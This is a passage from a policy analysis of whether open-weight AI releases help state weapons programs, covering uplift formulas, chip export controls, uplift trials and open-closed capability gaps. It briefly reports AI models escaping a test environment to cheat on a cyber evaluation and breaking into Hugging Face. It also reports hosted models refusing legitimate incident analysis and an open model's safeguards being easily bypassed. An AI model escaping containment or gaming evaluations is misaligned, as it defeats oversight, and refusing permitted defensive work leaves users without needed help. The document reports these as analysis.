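Amodei adds that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them. A neutral threshold would help because the United States and China could never agree on a list of adversaries but could agree on a limit that applies to every state. This diplomatic advantage would apply equally to hosted models.

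### When one's own side gains more

Many supporters of open release reject a fixed limit. They care about relative advantage, so they think a release that helps an adversary may still be worthwhile if it helps their own side more. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* made this case in November 2024 in reply to the reports about ChatBIT. Like Meta, it argued that the world would otherwise build on Chinese models, and that the PLA's use of an old Llama model mattered little when China had good models of its own.

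Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying models to rivals does not keep the United States ahead. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share of usage rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Their figures concern commercial use, so they show what American companies may lose by withholding models but have little bearing on weapons programs.

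A weighted sum expresses this view:

N = g × (own side's gains) − h × (adversaries' gains) − I.

Here g is the value of each month gained by one's own side, h is the harm from each month gained by an adversary, and I is the loss from being unable to reverse the release. The developer publishes if N is positive. A higher total in the first section's sum meant more danger, so this rule would give allies a negative weight in that sum.

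In the second example, with g and h both equal to 1 and I equal to 0, N is 10 − 5 = 5 if only one adversary gains 5 months, and the release looks worthwhile. With two such adversaries, N is 0, and with three it is −5. If an adversary's month does twice as much harm as an ally's month does good, N is 0 even with a single adversary. In the first example, N is 1 − 20 = −19, so a supporter of this view would withhold that model too.

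The sum puts no limit on how much an adversary can gain. A release that saved one's own side 40 months and an adversary 20 would score +20, although the adversary's gain would be more than three times the 6-month limit. Subtracting one gain from the other makes sense only if an improvement on one side can make up for an improvement on the other, as it might in logistics or aircraft maintenance. An ally's progress toward a biological weapon would not protect anyone from an adversary's, though its progress on vaccines or detectors might. For weapons of mass destruction, the relative-advantage argument therefore depends on defensive gains, and an ally's weapons uplift should not count in its favour.

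There is some evidence that the United States gains from open models. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that they could give the Pentagon more suppliers, let it run AI on its own secure computers, and help with specialised tasks. They would also make it easier to change contractors, since a new company could maintain a system whose weights it can inspect. The Pentagon has shown that it values being able to switch. For one new aircraft, the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder had not fully met the Army's requirements for open systems. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary, and the benefits it describes are to ordinary military work.

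NTIA wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how much open models contributed to rival countries' military research, and that the amount would depend on the country.

Cybersecurity offers a more direct case for the defensive gains that Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 open letter emphasise. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems that same month. The company's staff asked hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The incident does show an American company benefiting from weights published by a developer in a rival country. Amodei doubts that open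 access generally helps defenders more than attackers, mainly because of biology.

Commey also offers a mathematical version of the argument. If a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders can each look for a substitute, by stealing weights, for example, or using a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate λ. After t years, the chance that it is still without one is e^(−λt). Publication gives everyone the model at once, so the capability it adds for each group is

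q × e^(−λt),

where q is the model's usefulness to that group.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. The model is slightly more useful to the adversaries. At the one-year mark, publication adds about 0.43 units of capability for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so the defenders gain a little more. Other assumptions reverse this:

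- If defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, publication can add 0.82 units for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.
- If the model is five times as useful for attack, adversaries can gain 0.68 and defenders 0.61, even when adversaries would have found a substitute sooner.
- Small-scale attackers, who have few other ways to get a comparable model, gain almost its full usefulness.

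Commey then weights each group's gain by the harm or protection it produces and subtracts a penalty for irreversibility, much as in the sum above. He compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with default safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31.3%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges of assumptions to illustrate the argument, so these shares are not probabilities. Keeping control is best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones.

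Giving defenders access before the weights are published is one way to seek a relative advantage. It works only if they finish their protective measures before publication and before the adversary finds a substitute. With Commey's baseline figures, in which defenders need about five months on average, a head start of 1.72 years succeeds about 72% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. An average of five months is plausible for software repairs but optimistic for a vaccine.

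A relative calculation also depends on who makes it. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power, one that also gives Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their products for. An official in Beijing could make the same calculation as one in Washington, with the two sides reversed. Both could be right that publishing helps their own country's industry. But if both countries published for that reason, every weapons program in the world could use both countries' models.

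## Why the same weights help some states more than others

Two governments can download the same model, but its value to each one's weapons program depends on what else the program has. In the last section's second example, a release saved an ally 10 months and no adversary more than 5. Differences in computing power, skilled staff, private data, or materials and facilities can produce a gap like that.

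A state with a mature arsenal, such as Russia or the United States, has plenty of all four. A state with a new weapons program has little experience. States with no program differ widely. Japan, for instance, has nuclear reactors and a stock of plutonium, while many poorer countries have no nuclear industry.

### Computing power

A computer needs to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Meta's Muse Glimmer needs about 60 gigabytes of it before compression. The download page for the compressed model, meta-models' *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, offers a 16.8-gigabyte version for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory and a 19.7-gigabyte version for cards with 32. On average across 15 benchmarks, compression reduced accuracy by 1.0% in the smaller version and 0.2% in the larger one. An Apple laptop with an M4 Max processor can run the model at about 24 tokens a second,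 which is several times faster than most people read.

The largest open models need data-centre hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of earlier corrections. Low-rank adaptation, the cheap method that ChatBIT's makers used, can start from compressed weights and needs only somewhat more memory than running the model. These are rough estimates:

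| Task | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | A model with a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running it, compressed | 17–20 GB: a laptop or one graphics card | About 500 GB: one eight-chip server |
| Low-rank adaptation, compressed | 24–48 GB: one graphics card | 600–1,000 GB: one eight-chip server |
| Full fine-tuning | About 480 GB: one eight-chip server | About 16,000 GB: at least 15 eight-chip servers |

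States with mature arsenals have used supercomputers to simulate weapons for decades, so the hardware to run an open-weight model would add little to what they have. A new program under sanctions could run Muse Glimmer on a laptop and could probably smuggle in the single server it would need for a much larger model. A state with no program can usually buy or rent the hardware legally.

### The remote-access rule

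Chip controls can distinguish between states. The United States bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 a data centre in Malaysia could buy such chips and rent them to a Chinese company. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to old advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that using cloud services was not an export.

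The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of the gap. BIS issued the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and Cuba among the embargoed countries.

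Officials will consider each application separately. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and those that take them on later need one too. This gives the United States some of the powers that a developer loses by publishing weights, because a data centre can identify its customers, refuse them and cut them off.

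The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same document formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework, including its control on closed model weights. Even so, American policy now restricts hardware more tightly than before.

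The data-centre control leaves out commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see online, and separately sold high-bandwidth memory. It also leaves out small amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the calculation is

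1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The H200 has the same processing speed, so one eight-chip server uses about 1% of the allowance. Fully fine-tuning a trillion-weight model takes 15 servers, which still use only about 16%. Linked data centres share one allowance, so a large operator could reach it by serving many Chinese companies, but a weapons laboratory could rent what it needs from a smaller operator.

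The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule partly by citing the danger that AI could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction". The threshold addresses that danger only if it comes from states training their own leading models, which takes thousands of chips. A state that downloads a model doesn't need to repeat the training, so publishing weights gives every state the results of computing power that chip controls deny to some.

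### Skilled staff

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi draw on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers to argue that design relies on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Computer simulations still left much to a designer's judgement, and newcomers learned this judgement by working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designing and testing stopped for a generation, a later program would have to reinvent part of the skill.

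Later nuclear programs generally took longer than the first, even though everyone by then knew that a bomb was possible. Britain needed almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory. Britain spent much of that time producing nuclear material, so the dates alone can't show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

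Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reaches a similar conclusion about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Money and documents did not guarantee success. One Soviet plant took years to reproduce a process from another Soviet site, despite having the instructions and some of the experienced staff. Secrecy made the problem worse because managers kept teams apart, which prevented them from learning from each other.

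A model trained on text is a poor substitute for this kind of skill. It probably helps a new program with background knowledge, calculations and software, but does little to speed up staff training. A mature program already has people who can judge the model's answers and carry out its suggestions, though they have less to learn from it. A state with no program may have good scientists in neighbouring fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that AI could help experts like these bridge gaps between disciplines.

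### What uplift trials have measured

The fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned in the first section comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The trial's 57 participants did only computer-based tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding tasks, typically one each.

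The models helped much less with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

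Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further, with more people succeeding than in the other group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that hands-on skill is easier to learn by watching.

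In other trials, participants write plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested Amazon's models by having experts grade plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological plans. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and included no laboratory work.

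All four trials tested people with little expertise. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill because safety frameworks mostly concern non-experts. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit of AI in one of their tasks, but 84% of their participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale. Public trials have therefore largely not measured uplift to state teams.

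The novice results could overstate or understate how much a model would help a professional team. Such a team already knows much of what a model can explain, so it may gain less than novices do. But it can also spot mistakes, break a project into suitable questions and test the answers in its own laboratory, so it may gain much more. A trial with experienced scientists doing harmless research could give some indication, although it would not reproduce a state's secret data or facilities.

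### Private data

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, while North Korea carried out six between 2006 and 2017. A model could help a mature program compare its old test records with simulations. A new program has far fewer results to analyse, and a state that has never had a program has none of its own.

With open weights, a state can use its archive without showing it to an outside provider, and can also restore knowledge that the developer filtered out. Private data therefore tends to widen the advantage of states with established arsenals, although a new program could narrow the gap by stealing records or receiving them from a partner.

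### Materials and facilities

A model cannot supply nuclear material or a building in which to produce it. If a state can work on the design and the material at the same time, its program takes about as long as the slower of the two:

program time = the longer of design time and materials time.

Faster design helps only if design is the slower part. In these invented cases, the model halves design time for inexperienced states and cuts it by a quarter for an experienced one:

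| State | Design time | Materials time | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature arsenal, working on a new weapon | 24 months, cut to 18 | 0 months | 6 |
| New program | 36 months, cut to 18 | 60 months | 0 |
| No program, large civil nuclear industry | 36 months, cut to 18 | 12 months | 18 |
| No program, no nuclear industry | 36 months, cut to 18 | 120 months | 0 |

States that have the industry to build nuclear weapons but have never designed one gain the most from open weights. Several American allies fit that description. A threshold that counts nuclear uplift to any state could therefore plausibly block a release that a threshold counting only uplift to adversaries would allow.

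Governments apply different rules on nuclear materials to different states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to accept international inspections. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, made an exception to its rules for India. Once a model's weights are public, no one can restrict access to them by state in this way, because anyone can download the file.

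Materials for biological weapons are much harder to control. Vaccine makers, hospitals and universities use much of the same equipment as a biological weapons program, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. Most states with a modern pharmaceutical industry already have suitable buildings and supplies, so skill and organisation are more likely to hold them back. Chemical weapons fall in between, because international inspectors monitor certain chemicals and factories, but many ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses.

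### How far selection survives

These differences suggest that a government can let everyone have the weights and still deny adversaries the chips and materials they need to benefit from them. This is a reply to the argument that open release ends restriction by state. Khawam makes a related legal case for controls at chokepoints.

The reply defeats the second step of the argument in the first section, which went from equal access to the conclusion that nobody could deny the uplift to adversaries. An embargo on nuclear materials can deny the uplift to a new program by keeping its gain at or near zero, even after the program has downloaded the model. An embargo offers little protection against Russia or China, which already have the material, staff and test data.

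A developer should also avoid counting these controls twice. If it estimates that a model would save a new program 2 months, that figure should already reflect the program's difficulty in getting materials, so the developer can't cite the same embargo to excuse a gain above its limit. It also has to consider whether the embargo will last as long as the weights remain useful.

Chip controls become less effective as small models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, virologists scored 22.1% in their own areas of expertise and the leading model scored 43.8%. meta-models reports 37.0% for Muse Glimmer and 43.5% for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model of similar size. A model that fits on one graphics card can therefore roughly match a score that once led the test. High scores on such questions do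 not translate directly into laboratory success, as the trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can delay rivals but no longer determine who leads in AI. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, despite chip restrictions. Downloads are weak evidence about weapons work, but they show that a state without enough chips to train a good model has many good ones to choose from.

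Computing power could become more important if models take over more expert work, because a weapons program may want thousands of copies running at once, each checking calculations, writing software or reading reports. A state with more chips could run the equivalent of a larger staff. The American threshold would still allow roughly 95 eight-chip servers, each able to handle many tasks at once. Controls at that level might limit a vast automated research effort, but probably not one that replaced a few hundred specialists.

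Better models could also weaken the control on materials by helping engineers design and run the facilities that produce them. If a model cut the new program's materials time from 60 months to 45, the program would save 15 months instead of none. It would still have to build facilities large enough for inspectors or intelligence agencies to find. Biological weapons need no comparable industry, so if models come to replace the scarce skills needed to make them, governments will have much less left to withhold.

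## What one more release adds when comparable models are already public

Without the newest open-weight model, a weapons program could usually still download an older one or another company's. When Meta called Llama's role in ChatBIT irrelevant, part of its argument was that Chinese companies were publishing their own models.

### Marginal uplift

The idea behind Meta's reply was already known as "marginal risk". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held by Columbia University, traces it to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. Joelle Pineau of Meta, who later played down ChatBIT's small dataset,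 co-authored that paper.

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone assessing a model to work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

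They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

For a state's weapons program, the fourth step is a subtraction. Let v(s) be the months of work that a new model would save state s, compared with having no AI, and b(s) the months it could save with the best model it can already use. The marginal uplift is

m(s) = v(s) − b(s), or zero if the new model is no better.

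If b(s) includes only public models, this is marginal uplift as the first section defined it. Some states also have private models, which raise b(s) and lower the result. Suppose the best public model saves any program 7 months and a new open model would save 9. American laboratories can use closed models that save 12 months, and Chinese laboratories have closed models that save 10, so neither gains anything from the release. A country with no AI developers of its own gains 2 months. Meta's argument was about China, so even if it was right, we can't use it to work out what a release gives North Korea or Iran.

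### Meta's claim in 2024

When Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, nobody had published a comparable Chinese model. Baichuan-13B, a Chinese model of similar size, followed in July. LLaMA therefore gave Chinese researchers a head start of perhaps five months, and ChatBIT's makers were reporting progress by September. By November 2024, when Meta answered Reuters, they could have downloaded much better Chinese models, so Meta was right that its old model no longer mattered much.

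It would have been harder to say the same of Meta's newest model. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averages scores on four benchmarks, with the best result of each period set to 100. Llama 2 70B scored only 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap for open models in July 2024, with a score of 86. In December, the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.1, nearly matching the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the ChatBIT story appeared, Meta's current model was probably the strongest that anyone could download, so it offered the PLA something extra.

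### The PLA turns to DeepSeek

The PLA soon began asking for Chinese models by name. Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A Reuters review, published by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and a reference to Alibaba's Qwen in one.

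*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several requests. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths, which is close to what ChatBIT was for. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, produce propaganda, or support a cyber training range with functions such as "intelligent attack".

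In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research using DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own R1 model. The laboratory therefore probably wanted to run a modified version of Llama, six months after Meta called Llama's role irrelevant. But it also listed Qwen, so it may not have needed Llama.

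Procurement notices show what units want, but units don't always get it. Reuters reporters could not establish whether all the products had been built, according to the Jerusalem Post's copy of their story. Dozens of documents are also very few for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Cheung and Lau report doubts inside the PLA, including a complaint that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But the head of a technical committee at a Chinese fighter-aircraft institute said in 2025 that his team was already using DeepSeek. The institute belongs to AVIC, the aircraft maker whose researchers had earlier used Llama 2 to study radar jamming.

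These documents show that the PLA had a domestic substitute for Llama in ordinary military work, which supports Meta's argument, but none of them concerns nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. McFaul and Bresnick add that many of the Chinese models were trained on American-designed chips, and that developers reportedly also used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Some of the strength of Chinese models may therefore come from American technology, even when no American company publishes its weights.

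### How far open models trail closed ones

A release's marginal uplift depends on how far the new model is ahead of the public ones. If a leading American company published its best model, everyone would get abilities that open models might otherwise reach some months later. Several groups have estimated this lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open one.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had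 measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares a later model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on a combined index of cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that result to October 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag between open and closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score on a general index. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since Kimi's release.

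| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December |

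Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. A model can be good at short tasks but fail in a long attack, though AISI treats its network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Whether the test is public also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the longer figure may better reflect how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

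All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that customers can use. Companies may have better models they have not released, which would make the true lag longer.

The estimates also provide little evidence about weapons of mass destruction, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one evaluation that included biology, by the non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks.

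### What an American release adds now

Meta's argument is stronger today than in 2024, because most of the best open models are Chinese. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published Ergo, the strongest American open model on Raschka's list. Ergo scored 323, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks and scored 337, so Ergo's release added nothing to the general ability the PLA could already download.

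Ergo might still do better at some particular task, since a general score averages over many. It is also much smaller, with about 1.1 trillion weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives Kimi's size as 3 trillion. At half a byte per weight, Kimi needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory and Ergo about 550, so Kimi needs two of the eight-chip H200 servers described in the last section and Ergo needs one. The PLA can easily afford the second server, but a small program under sanctions might not be able to get it.

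The argument does not apply to the leading closed models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index. If Anthropic published that model's weights, every state would gain an ability that no open model yet offers.

When a release adds nothing for any state, it makes no difference whether a threshold counts uplift to allies. The dispute over neutral and adversary-only thresholds therefore matters most for the few releases that can do more than the models already public.

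### Chinese weights in American hands

An official in Beijing who worried about helping rivals would face the same problem as one in Washington. GLM 5.2, a Chinese company's model, helped the American company Hugging Face investigate and recover from the July 2026 intrusion by American models. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face said its agents did in hours what would usually take days, and it could keep sensitive data on its own machines.

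GLM 5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it was more useful to Hugging Face that week. The closed models had refused the job because their providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. In the formula above, b(s) depends on what a user can get a model to do. The best hosted models may also refuse a state program's questions, so an open model can have a large marginal uplift even when much stronger closed models exist.

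Lower cost is another reason for American users to choose Chinese weights. AISI estimated that a long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The debate in Washington and Beijing

American officials threatened action against Chinese developers in July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table."

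Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. He also warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

An Entity List designation would do little to limit access to a company's weights, because it restricts what Americans may supply to the company, not what they may download from it. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and Hugging Face was running its model eighteen months later. Treasury sanctions can go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a company. They might discourage businesses from using its new models, but they would not remove the copies already on American servers.

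Uren opposes an outright ban because Chinese open models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and do security work that American models refuse. In the industry letter they published on 24 July, Nvidia and others warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas" and ask lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. More than 200 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI and Google, which keep their own strongest models closed. The letter discusses attackers and defenders in cybersecurity but does not mention weapons programs, so it does not address a model that would help a state build a pathogen.

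The cyber argument has since become harder for supporters of open release to make. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, and knew of no case where attackers had successfully used open models for this. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Lambert (2026), whose newsletter had signed the July letter, describes a wave of serious software flaws in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

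The Chinese government has its own reasons to hesitate before restricting open-weight models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". Open release brings Chinese companies attention, investors and foreign users. It also helps them cope with a shortage of chips, because other companies can run the published weights on their own computers. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3.

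Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because China already watches its internet closely. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to change it. Since the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials found their risks acceptable.

Uren predicted in July that the supply of highly capable open models was ending, but it had not ended by December. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after China proposed its new export catalogue, which would give open releases an automatic licence.

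### A series of small steps

If developers judge each release only against the last one, they can pass any fixed limit without a single release looking dangerous. Suppose the limit is 6 months, as in the earlier examples, and the best public model already saves a weapons program 3. Five developers then publish in turn, each adding 2 months:

| Release | Months saved, compared with no AI | Months added | Allowed by a fixed limit of 6? | Allowed by a marginal limit of 6? |
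|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 7 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Third | 9 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 11 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Fifth | 13 | 2 | No | Yes |

After n releases, the program saves 3 + 2n months. By the fifth release, the total is more than twice the limit, even though each developer added only 2 months. A lower marginal limit would not solve the problem, because developers could release smaller improvements. A company whose new model added 8 months at once could publish four intermediate versions and pass the test each time.

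AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models has broadly held since July, while open models have improved. Whatever closed models can do today will therefore probably be public within months.

A fixed limit also has a weakness. If the second developer in the table obeys it and withholds its model, but a foreign company publishes an equally good one five months later, the weapons program still saves 7 months of work, although the savings begin later. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that open models had closed so much of the gap that the debate over restricting one of Anthropic's models was moot.

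Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a fair test of what restraint achieves. In April 2026 it gave the model, which could build complex cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, Anthropic judged that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was defending its own decision, but the American government's testing centre, CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

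Anthropic's restraint therefore gained about five months. That delay was useful for repairing software, but it would help much less against a weapons program that lasts for years.

How much delay a developer can cause by withholding a model also depends on how that model compares with public ones. A company far ahead can keep a capability from everyone for months, but one that trails the public models, as Amazon did with Ergo, can delay almost nothing.

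Developers who believe restraint is futile can also make it so. An American developer may publish because it expects a Chinese rival to, while the rival publishes because it expects the same of the Americans. In the example, the total would stay at 5 months if both held back but would rise to 7 for every state if either published. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show a need for coordination but cannot create it.

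Developers and governments could track both the marginal and total figures. The marginal figure better shows what one company's decision will change, and in calculating it a company should count only models that people can already download, not ones it expects from rivals. The total, measured against a fixed baseline, is more useful for judging how much help is available to weapons programs. When the total nears the limit, a single developer can delay a further rise, but keeping the total within the limit would take an agreement that covers both American and Chinese companies.

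## How developers' safety frameworks treat state programs and open release

No such agreement exists. The closest is a set of voluntary commitments from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for severe risks, but each company sets its own in a safety framework, a policy that also lists the safeguards a model needs at each level of risk.

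### Which attackers the thresholds cover

Most frameworks classify attackers by skill and resources, not by nationality. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons, and "Critical" if it lets experts create a highly dangerous new weapon. Government scientists would count as experts, but OpenAI has no separate threshold for state programs.

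Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which might include a poor country's small program but not a rich country's large one. Amazon's February 2025 framework is even narrower. Its weapons threshold covers only uplift to a "non-subject matter expert" beyond what public research and tools already provide.

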